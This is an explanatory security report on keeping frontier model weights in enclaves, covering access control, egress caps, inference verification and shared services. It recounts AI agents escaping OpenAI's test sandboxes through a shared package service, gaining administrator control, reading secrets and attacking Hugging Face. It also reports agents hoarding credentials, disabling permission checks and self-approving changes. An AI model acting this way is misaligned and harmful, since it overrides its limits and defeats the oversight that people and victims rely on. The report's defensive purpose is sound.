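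NSA recommends that administrators ideally reach the controller only from a dedicated workstation that plugs directly into it and is never used for email or web browsing. If they must work remotely, they should use a separate management network. NSA also recommends multifactor authentication, encrypted connections, narrow permissions for automated tools and a log of every request to the programming interface. Switches should accept instructions only from a controller that proves its identity cryptographically. NIAP, the US government body that certifies security products, has since published requirements for these controllers in its *PP-Module for Software-Defined Networking Controllers* (2026).

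The controller also belongs in the reachability graph, as does the subnet manager on an InfiniBand network, because an intruder who reaches either one can add arrows to the graph. If one controller sets the rules for the switch, the DPU, the host firewall and the containers, these four would not count as independent layers under RAND's definition.

People who don't think of themselves as network administrators may also be able to change the rules. Many companies keep network rules in files on a code server and apply approved changes automatically. In such a laboratory, anyone who can approve a change to those files can open the enclave, and so can an AI coding agent with the same permission. NVIDIA's InfiniBand software lets customers, which it calls tenants, create partitions and assign their own machines to them, after checking that the partition and the machine belong to the same tenant.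 If a laboratory runs its enclave and its research cluster under one tenant account, machines in both will pass that check, so a researcher's stolen login might be enough to put a research machine in the enclave's partition. The enclave needs its own account with different administrators, and the laboratory should store the enclave's rules where research staff and their agents can't edit them.

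## Controlling who and what may reach the weights

Even strict network rules permit some connections into the enclave. The laboratory has to decide which people and programs may use them, and what each may do once connected.

### Use, run or read

| Permission | What it allows | Who needs it | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use access | Sending text to the model and receiving its answers | Most staff, customers, contractors and AI agents | Answers, until someone cuts off the access |
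| Run access | Running approved code inside the enclave, next to the weights | Researchers who train the model or study how it works | Whatever the code can send out |
| Read access | Opening, copying and moving the weight files | Storage software and a few engineers | The model itself, permanently |

Most staff need only use or run access. Someone who builds a product or tests a model for harmful answers needs only the answers. A researcher who studies the numbers inside the model needs more, but the accelerators can load the weights and return the measurements, so the researcher need not open the files. Read access is for unusual jobs, such as repairing a corrupted checkpoint, and an approved program can do much of that work too. Debugging is harder to handle this way, because an engineer may want to inspect the memory of a crashed job, and that memory contains the weights.

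Run access is the hardest to limit, because code that can load the weights can also try to send them out. If nobody reviews the code and the enclave doesn't restrict the code's output, run access amounts to read access.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) similarly defines two kinds of insider. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a "sophisticated" one has standing access or can request it for a limited time. The company's level 3 protections are meant to stop only basic insiders. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, this was still true in August 2026. Because the terms describe access rather than skill, any researcher who can request run access counts as sophisticated, and the protections are not meant to stop them. A laboratory can shrink that group by giving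 people only use access wherever that is enough.

### The contractors who used models without permission

Access to use a model spreads quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies, but Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Roughly 50,000 people also gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic accepts that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

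That April, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at vendors that label training data who had used models outside their assigned work. They had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a service. Anthropic disclosed the case in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* probably describes the same case.

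The key let the contractors use the model, so Anthropic could end the leak by cutting them off. That would have achieved nothing if they had copied the weights. The 90 minutes are also less impressive because the contractors had already had access for weeks. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is describes any attempt to reach the weights, so the case is weak evidence about how well Anthropic's boundary would have resisted one.

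Unauthorized use of a model can still give away some of its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation was also thezvi's main concern about the contractor case in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they measurably improve the other model. A program with a stolen key could collect that many in two weeks by sending about 700 requests a day. An enclave can't prevent this, because the answers leave through the interface that customers use.

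### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain pattern appears inside a protected model when it gives false answers. The experiment loads the weights, runs the model on 5,000 questions and returns one score per question, so the researcher needs run access.

The request starts on a laptop that the laboratory manages. The laptop proves its identity with a cryptographic key stored in its security chip, and the access system checks that its software is up to date. Anthropic lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, and only approved software can run on employees' devices. Someone who steals the researcher's password but uses another computer is refused at this step.

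Next, the researcher touches a hardware security key, a small device that answers a one-time challenge from the login page. The answer works only for the genuine web address, so a fake login page can't reuse it.

The policy decision point then checks the researcher's role, the chosen model and the signature on the code, and can grant permission for this job only.

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. For this to work well, the approver should see what the employee's code does, which model it will load and how much data will come out. The approval should cover only one exact version of the code, or an intruder could wait for approval and then substitute a different program.

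The access system now issues a one-hour credential directly to the job inside the enclave, so the laptop never holds it. The credential lets the job load one model and write to one results folder. A log records both people's names, the code version and the amount of data that left the enclave, and it goes to a server where neither person can edit it. When the credential expires, the enclave must also close any connection the job still has open, because some systems check a credential only when a connection starts.

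Anthropic requires users of its privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen login, but a thief with a fast link can copy out a whole model in minutes. Expiry is more useful against thieves who find a credential later, in an old log or a forgotten file.

### Training jobs, build systems and AI agents

A training job can't touch a hardware key to authenticate. It may run for weeks and be interrupted unexpectedly several times a day, and it has to reload a checkpoint each time. If a second person had to approve every restart, thousands of accelerators would sit idle until the approval came. The practical solution is to approve the whole run once and let the job renew its own short-lived credentials.

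Automatic renewal makes credential expiry less useful, because an intruder who controls the job also receives each new credential. But the alternative is often a permanent password in a configuration file, which works for anyone who finds it and may still work after the project ends. The job should be able to read and write only its own checkpoints, even if the person who started it has much broader access. Its identity should stop working when the run ends.

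Compromised identities were behind 83% of intrusions into cloud systems in the second half of 2025, according to daily.dev's *83% of Cloud Breaches Start with Identity*, a summary of a Google report. Once inside, attackers increasingly relied on accounts and long-lived tokens that belonged to programs.

A build system, which turns source code into runnable software, may have no permission to read weights. But if it also signs the code that enters the enclave, an intruder who controls it can sign malicious code, which will run next to the weights. The laboratory should keep the signing key on a separate system that signs a change only after a person has reviewed it.

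An AI agent often works with the login of whoever started it, so it can do everything that person can. Agents may also look for more credentials. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model very occasionally used credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. NDTV quotes Anthropic as observing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal trials.

Agents can pass their permissions on to other agents too. ai.rud.is recounts an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off. Staff discovered these agents when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm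 this. The company now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

An agent is safer with its own identity, which should have permission for one task and expire when the task ends. Any agent it starts should have the same permissions or fewer.

### Stolen sessions and careless approvals

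After a login, a service usually gives the browser or program a session token that it accepts in place of another login. Malware on the researcher's laptop can copy the token and act as the researcher without the hardware key. Anthropic's customers have had this problem, and the company responded by revoking sessions and removing stored payment methods. Abdullahi points out in *Anthropic Warning* that stronger account protections can't eliminate the risk once malware has reached a device that is already logged in.

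A laboratory can tie each token to the key in the laptop's security chip, so that a copied token will not work on another machine. Malware on the laptop can still use the token. The second approval may stop a request made by malware, but only if the approver checks it with the researcher some other way, such as by phone.

Two-party approval also gets weaker as more people become eligible to approve, if the requester can choose the approver. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of controlling any given approver's account, independently of the others. An intruder who can choose among approvers has a 14% chance of finding at least one compromised account with three approvers and a 64% chance with 20. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance that a single request goes to a compromised account stays at 5% regardless of the number of approvers.

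An AI agent may even approve its own request through a second account. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and then approved it from another account it controlled, according to ai.rud.is. An approval system that only counts accounts would not prevent this. The system should instead require two hardware keys, which the laboratory has issued to two different people.

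Honest approvers can become careless. Anthropic found this among employees who review commands from its coding agent, Claude Code, before it runs them. Their reviews seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because they so rarely find anything malicious. Most users also automatically approved code changes and simple commands. People may take more care over a request to use protected weights, but a team that approves 40 routine jobs a day could easily develop the same habit.

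The best remedy is probably to ask for fewer approvals. A laboratory could approve a standard type of experiment once, with fixed limits on its output, and require a second person only for unusual requests. It could also occasionally send approvers fake requests that they should refuse, and measure how often they approve them.

### Accounts that can grant access

An intruder may be able to bypass all of these checks by attacking the systems used to verify people's identities. Many companies use one identity provider, a central login service, for email, code and most other systems. When somebody logs in, the provider signs a short statement naming the user, and other systems accept the statement if the signature is valid. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge statements about any employee. If the enclave relies on the provider's statements, the intruder can pose as both the researcher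 and the approver without either person's hardware key, and the enclave's log will record the forged logins as those of the two real employees, with no sign that any rule was broken.

Even without the signing key, an administrator of the identity provider might be able to register a new hardware key in the researcher's name, reset the approver's account or add their own account to the list of approvers. Helpdesk staff who replace lost keys may have some of the same powers. In such a laboratory, an intruder could defeat two-party approval by taking over one account on the research network.

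Specialised hardware can hold a signing key and use it without revealing it. This prevents an intruder from copying the key, but someone who controls the server connected to that hardware may still be able to request signatures.

The enclave therefore needs its own list of approved people, devices and hardware keys. It can still check the company's identity provider and refuse access to anyone who isn't a current employee, but passing that check should not be enough to get in. The company could then use the identity provider to remove someone's access when they leave, but an intruder who controlled the identity provider couldn't use it to grant access.

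Any change to the enclave's access list should need two of its own administrators, working on machines they don't use for anything else. The same applies to the emergency account that many organisations keep for when their login system fails. A laboratory could split that account's credential between two safes and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses the account.

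## Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder who gets past the traffic rules and access checks still has to copy the weights out of the enclave. An egress limit caps how much data can leave. It works because weights take up terabytes, while most of what researchers need from the enclave is text and scores.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed limiting outbound data to protect model weights in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* in February 2024. Model weights are much larger than most secrets that defenders protect, such as emails or source code. At the extreme, he suggested, a developer could cap the total data leaving its inference servers so tightly that no attacker could get a whole model out. The cap applies regardless of how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model outputs, notes that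 if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the rate at which the thief can copy them out. The 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB. Copying them out would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second (125 MB per second), 2.3 days at 10 MB per second, and 231 days at 100 kB per second.

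A thief who shrinks the file first needs less time.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 MB per second | At 100 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| Weights in a 4-bit format | 0.56 TB | 1.2 hours | 16 hours | 65 days |
| A copy 16 times smaller than the 16-bit weights | 0.125 TB | 17 minutes | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
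| A copy 100 times smaller | 0.02 TB | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

Lossless compression doesn't help the thief much. Cloudflare's *Unweight* shrank one model by 22% without changing its weights. According to the project's technical report (Nikulin, 2026), it is hard to do better because eight of the bits in a common 16-bit format are almost incompressible. The other eight hold only about 2.6 bits of information, so the most anyone could save is about a third.

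A thief can also accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After they retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

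Their evidence for higher ratios is weaker. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the repaired model. A 7-billion-parameter model that they compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, with much less retraining, scored 48.5% on the same multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%. The ratios also start from 16-bit weights, so a model already in a 4-bit format would shrink less. Even so, it is optimistic for a laboratory to plan around the 2 TB file, and 0.1 TB per trillion parameters seems a safer assumption.

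Normal traffic takes up part of the cap. If answers to customers use 8 of the 10 MB per second, an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed has only 2 MB per second left and needs 11.6 days to copy 2 TB. Using the whole cap would be faster, but customers would stop getting answers and somebody would investigate. The spare capacity grows at night, when fewer people use the model, unless the cap falls with demand.

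A cap on how fast each site can send data protects less when several sites hold the same weights. If five sites are each capped at 10 MB per second, an intruder in all five can take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in 11 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

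The full formula for the time a thief needs to move the weights out is *T* = *S* / (*c* × *n* × *r*), where *S* is the size of the weights, *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress them, *n* is the number of exits and *r* is the spare rate at each. With 16-fold compression, five exits and a spare rate of 2 MB per second at each, a thief could move a 2 TB model out in 3.5 hours. The simple calculation for a 10 MB per second cap gave 2.3 days.

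Brown and colleagues also convert the time into the thief's chance of success. If staff have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If nobody is watching, *p* is zero and the thief eventually succeeds. With a daily chance of 1%, a 231-day theft succeeds about 10% of the time and a 14-day theft about 87%. A fixed daily chance is a simplification, because a monitoring system that misses a theft for a month may well keep missing it.

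### Software and hardware caps

A software cap is a setting in a firewall, a switch or a cloud network. Staff can change it in minutes, give each service its own limit and allow short bursts while capping the daily total. But an intruder who gains access to the network controller can change it just as quickly.

A hardware cap comes from equipment that cannot run any faster. An old 10-megabit Ethernet link, for example, carries at most 1.25 MB per second, so transferring 2 TB would take at least 18.5 days regardless of software settings. Raising the cap requires sending someone to replace the equipment, which is inconvenient in an emergency. A laboratory could combine a hardware cap high enough for its busiest hour with a lower software limit that follows normal use and raises an alarm when traffic exceeds it.

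Either kind of cap works only on the links it covers. A backup line, the emergency management network or a technician's laptop could each provide another way out. The laboratory has to cap these as well, or make sure data cannot leave through them.

### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls on the environments that hold its weights. Many of the more than 100 security controls it had added followed established practice, but it described this one as experimental. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. The company expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also saw the controls as preparation for moving weights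 to air-gapped networks, if that became necessary.

According to Anthropic's announcement, an early benefit of building the controls was that the company had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. In February 2026, it listed egress controls first among its notable protections for weights, but claimed only that they make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

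The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. Item SC-7(10) in that catalogue requires organisations to prevent data theft and test their defences regularly. For weight enclaves, the draft adds a physical, hardware-enforced limit on outbound bandwidth. The limit should still hold if monitoring fails or an intruder gets around the other protections.

SC-7(10) in the draft relies on the protected models being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the laboratory needs other controls. The draft doesn't set a rate limit, so each laboratory has to calculate one from the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

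### What uses up the cap

The draft's assumption probably fails for a busy public service. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post that accompanies the compression paper, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap just high enough for that text would let the whole model out in a day. The estimate scales up figures from OpenRouter, a service that handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025, and the scaling is partly a guess. A commenter on the post, working mainly from Google's figures, estimated that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB a day and that a model is also 1 to 10 TB.

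The post's solution is to compress the text before it leaves and unpack it outside, so that the laboratory can lower the cap. Language models compress text well because they can predict much of what comes next. On real chatbot conversations, a small model with topic-specific add-ons cut the text to about 9% of its original size.

The thief can also compress the weights. If the laboratory compresses its 1 TB of daily text to 0.09 TB and lowers the cap to match, a thief who has shrunk the 2 TB model to 0.125 TB needs about a day and a half to send it out, compared with two days if neither side compresses anything. According to the post, text is more compressible than weights. This is true if the copy of the weights must be exact, but may not be if the thief can repair a damaged copy.

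*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a much more extreme method. A weaker model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a stronger model inside replies with ten bits. In tests with two of Anthropic's models, this recovered 23% to 72% of the performance gap between them on easier problems and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The method isn't ready for customers, and it works worst on hard problems, where they most need the stronger model.

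Internal use is easier to fit under a cap. To make the theft of a 0.125 TB copy take a year, a laboratory would need to cap output at about 4 kB per second, or 340 MB a day. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kB, so this cap could be enough for about 11,000 people. It might be too low for one small team that uses AI agents. The blog post puts the output for about 20 people working on AI safety, including their coding agents, at 0.7 GB a day, about twice the cap.

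Any useful cap is too low for copying checkpoints between sites. A 14 TB checkpoint would take 16 days at 10 MB per second, so the SL5 draft proposes moving such files on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that some reinforcement learning could run across several sites if staff carried updates between them on drives once a day. But the cap doesn't limit data carried out on a drive, so the laboratory needs to control who can write to drives and who carries them out.

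Logs can also exceed the cap of 10 MB per second. If 20,000 accelerators each send 1 kB of readings per second, the total is 20 MB per second.

Research data can be as large as the weights. At four bytes each, the 5,000 scores in the earlier example total 20 kB and would leave in a fifth of a second at 100 kB per second. Suppose the researcher instead wants all the numbers that the model's layers produce while it processes the 5,000 questions. If the questions average 200 tokens and the model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 16-bit numbers per token, the data totals 2 TB and would take 231 days to leave at the same rate.

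Such an experiment can still run if the analysis happens inside the enclave and only the result leaves. Thiergart and colleagues recommend putting systems that need a lot of data inside, combining results before they leave, and removing the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. This saves bandwidth but puts more software in the enclave with the weights, all of which the laboratory has to review and sign. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would also have to move inside.

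### Checking that the answers come from the model

An intruder who controls the inference servers could hide stolen data inside ordinary-looking answers. Inference verification addresses this by checking that each answer is one the stated model would have produced.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one using numbers it generates from a starting value called the seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, the software should pick the same tokens again, so a separate trusted server can replay a finished answer and check each choice. This takes less computing time than writing the answer did, because the server can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues say this kind of processing is typically three to ten times faster.

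Even untampered answers don't always match the checker's results exactly, because different machines round numbers slightly differently. The checker therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, so an intruder can still hide a little data in the answers. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an intruder could get out to less than 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through its answers would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

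These are strong results, but the largest model tested is small by frontier standards. The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside the enclave, on separate hardware and software that the same intruder is unlikely to control. The method covers only the model's answers, so stolen data in a log file or a folder of research results would bypass it.

A laboratory may not have to check every answer. *DiFR* (2025), which develops a closely related method, argues that random samples are enough to reveal a systematic problem. If a laboratory checks a random 1% of answers and an intruder has altered 1,000 of them, the chance that the sample includes none of the altered answers is about 1 in 23,000. For sampling to work, the intruder must not be able to predict which answers the laboratory will check, and the check must be able to detect altered answers.

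Cryptographic proofs would let somebody check an answer without rerunning the model, but they are slow. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the layers, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also warns that a valid proof is only as reliable as the model description behind it, and that a system that accepts honest answers in tests may still accept dishonest ones. Replaying answers seems the better choice inside an enclave, where the laboratory already has the weights and can run its own trusted server.

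In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one extremely rare and harmless glitch. Signatures can reveal tampering in transit, but a compromised inference server might sign a false answer, so the check against the weights is still necessary. Anthropic did not report how well the prototype detects deliberate theft. It dropped the project's earlier name, "provable inference", because formal proof is only one of several ways to get high assurance.

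### How much to rely on a cap

Slowing the transfer does not stop a thief who can wait. RAND assumes its most capable attackers have several years, which is enough time for even a 231-day theft. Rinberg and colleagues reply that a model stolen that slowly may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. This is a good answer if the thief is a commercial rival, but a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon will still be able to do so two years later.

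The delay also helps only if somebody notices the theft. Anthropic's contractors had unauthorised access to its models for several weeks before an outside tip exposed them. At 100 kB per second, 181 GB could leave in three weeks. That is less than a tenth of the 2 TB file, but more than the whole 0.125 TB copy.

The cap protects small models much less. A 30-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format is about 17 GB and would leave in two days at 100 kB per second. Some laboratories and their customers also adapt models with small sets of add-on weights, which are 10 to 200 MB according to the blog post. A 100 MB set would leave in 17 minutes. The laboratory has to depend on its other controls to protect these, as well as source code and research notes. Distillation also gets around the cap, although Brown and colleagues note that the resulting models are usually much weaker than the original.

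Holden Karnofsky, who led a revision of Anthropic's safety policy, calls egress controls "a pretty good bet" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), though he thinks there is room for debate. He is no longer sure that protecting weights is the most important part of security, partly because he now better understands how hard it is to protect them from the strongest attackers. He also worries that Anthropic focused on a few prominent controls and neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wider range of threats.

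Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably meet its level 3 standard without egress controls if the standard excludes sophisticated insiders, as the published version does. The controls would then matter most against attackers the standard doesn't cover. This supports his view that a laboratory with weak basic security should fix that before adding egress controls. But the two kinds of work overlap, because a laboratory can't set a sensible cap on outgoing data until it has found every route by which data leaves.

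## Shared services that connect both sides, and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Data can leave an enclave through services that the enclave can't easily do without. Its jobs depend on software from outside, and the staff who maintain it need to know when something breaks. Laboratories often meet these needs with shared services that machines on both sides of the boundary can reach.

| Service | Why the enclave needs it | How it could become a transitive path |
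|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Jobs rely on libraries from outside authors | The service downloads files from the internet, so a machine inside may be able to send requests out through it |
| Container images | Accelerators start their jobs from these files | Anyone who can replace a stored image can choose what runs next to the weights |
| Code builds | Researchers' code has to become runnable software | An intruder in the build system can add code of their own |
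| Training data | Models learn from it | Both sides may be able to write to the same storage, and the link has to be fast |
| Logs | Staff outside need to see errors and alarms | Data flows out all the time, and some log collectors can also send commands in |
| Secrets | Jobs need passwords and keys | A single store may hold credentials for both sides |
| Time | Credentials expire by the clock, and logs need accurate times | A false time could make an expired credential valid again, and a flawed time server is one more machine to attack |

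A shared service often has more network access than the machines that use it. A package service, for example, fetches files from the internet for machines without internet access. If one of those machines can get the service to send some other request, it is in effect using the service's connection. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy".

Many services also store what one machine writes and let another machine read it. If a laptop saves a file to shared storage and a job inside the enclave reads it, data has crossed the boundary. The reachability graph described earlier would not show this route, because neither machine opened a connection to the other.

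### How agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that runs an agent's commands. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

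The sandboxes had no direct internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Many sandboxes shared this service and logged in with the same credential. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the service could reach the internet for the limited purpose of downloading packages.

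Agents began misusing the service in the spring. On 12 May, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and added their own. They could do this with the shared credential, without exploiting a security flaw. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time, but its significance was not apparent to the people who led the response in July. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service.

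The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found evidence of an administrator-level compromise, and on 5 July they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

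Agents found another flaw in the same product and reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Later that day they set up a new message board, this time writing messages as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that agents could do this with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

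On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent got around them by going through the package service.

Agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

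### How agents took over a research cluster

OpenAI describes the attack on its own infrastructure as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although both involved the package service. On 13 July, agents stole the key the service used to sign administrator logins. Six days later, agents running on another research model in a different test run found signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a part of the service anyone could read without logging in. They used it to gain administrator access again, then took administrator control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines.

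OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud secrets store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took over one of the cluster's underlying machines, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the test runs.

More than five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first shutdowns. In that time, an attacker could take 200 GB out of an enclave with an egress limit of 10 MB per second, enough for a heavily compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model. If the limit were low enough to make theft take months, the attacker could take only a small part of the weights during a delay of this length.

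Responders continued containment from 20 July. They deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster and at first blocked all outbound network access from jobs in the research environment. It then removed the package service from that environment, eight weeks after agents first used it to reach the internet.

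### What the agents reached

| System | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Package service | Agents gained administrator control more than once |
| Research cluster | Agents gained administrator control on 19 July |
| Cloud secrets store | Agents read 956 secrets |
| Research network boundary | Agents created public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the internal environment |
| Stored container image | Agents replaced a trusted image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the replacement |
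| Customer data and products | No effect |
| Model weights | No statement on whether agents reached them |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator-level access to only part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

The technical report mentions weights only in its account of the response. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all jobs that used the family of research models involved and locked down the models' weights. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family.

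OpenAI calls that checkpoint "low-traffic" and doesn't explain why it turned up six days after the others. The company also moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them, which normally means replacing their encryption keys.

These steps are sensible precautions, not evidence of a theft. The sandboxes ran the agents' commands and did not need to hold the models, so the weights may have been well out of reach. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to weight storage. The commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* calls on OpenAI to show that the model did not copy itself elsewhere, though it concedes that such copying doesn't seem very likely. The mention of "original research locations" suggests that some checkpoints had been in ordinary research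 storage, which an enclave would have prevented.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which checked its key findings with help from the security company CrowdStrike. METR's investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or try to confirm OpenAI's report. In July, OpenAI (2026) first described agents moving through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The August report instead identifies the package service as the main way out.

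The agents escaped from evaluation sandboxes that OpenAI had not built as a weight enclave, so the incident can't show how effective signed code, a separate access list or a hardware egress limit would have been. But it shows that blocking direct internet access is not enough when a shared service has that access, and that repairing one flaw in such a service may delay an escape by only a couple of days. An enclave that used the same kind of package service would have the same weakness.

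### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six of those runs. In each incident, a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and broke into the systems of a real organisation.

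The models didn't have to escape from anything to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Their instructions said that they had no internet access. The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the incidents are little evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

The three incidents that Anthropic found in late July show how long a wrong setting can go unnoticed, since the earliest dates from April. A test connection to any public website would have exposed the mistake. It would have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the direct connection was closed, so a laboratory also has to test what its shared services will do on a machine's behalf.

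Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify that configuration before every test.

### Safer ways across the boundary

The simplest improvement is to have fewer shared services, and Anthropic retired some of its own during a security effort that began in April. The enclave will still need some things from outside, such as a new version of a mathematics library that a researcher wants for a job that loads the weights.

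The laboratory could send the library in through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Staff download the library outside and send it to a package store inside the enclave. Jobs can read from that store, but they can't use it to send requests to the internet, as OpenAI's agents did to get out.

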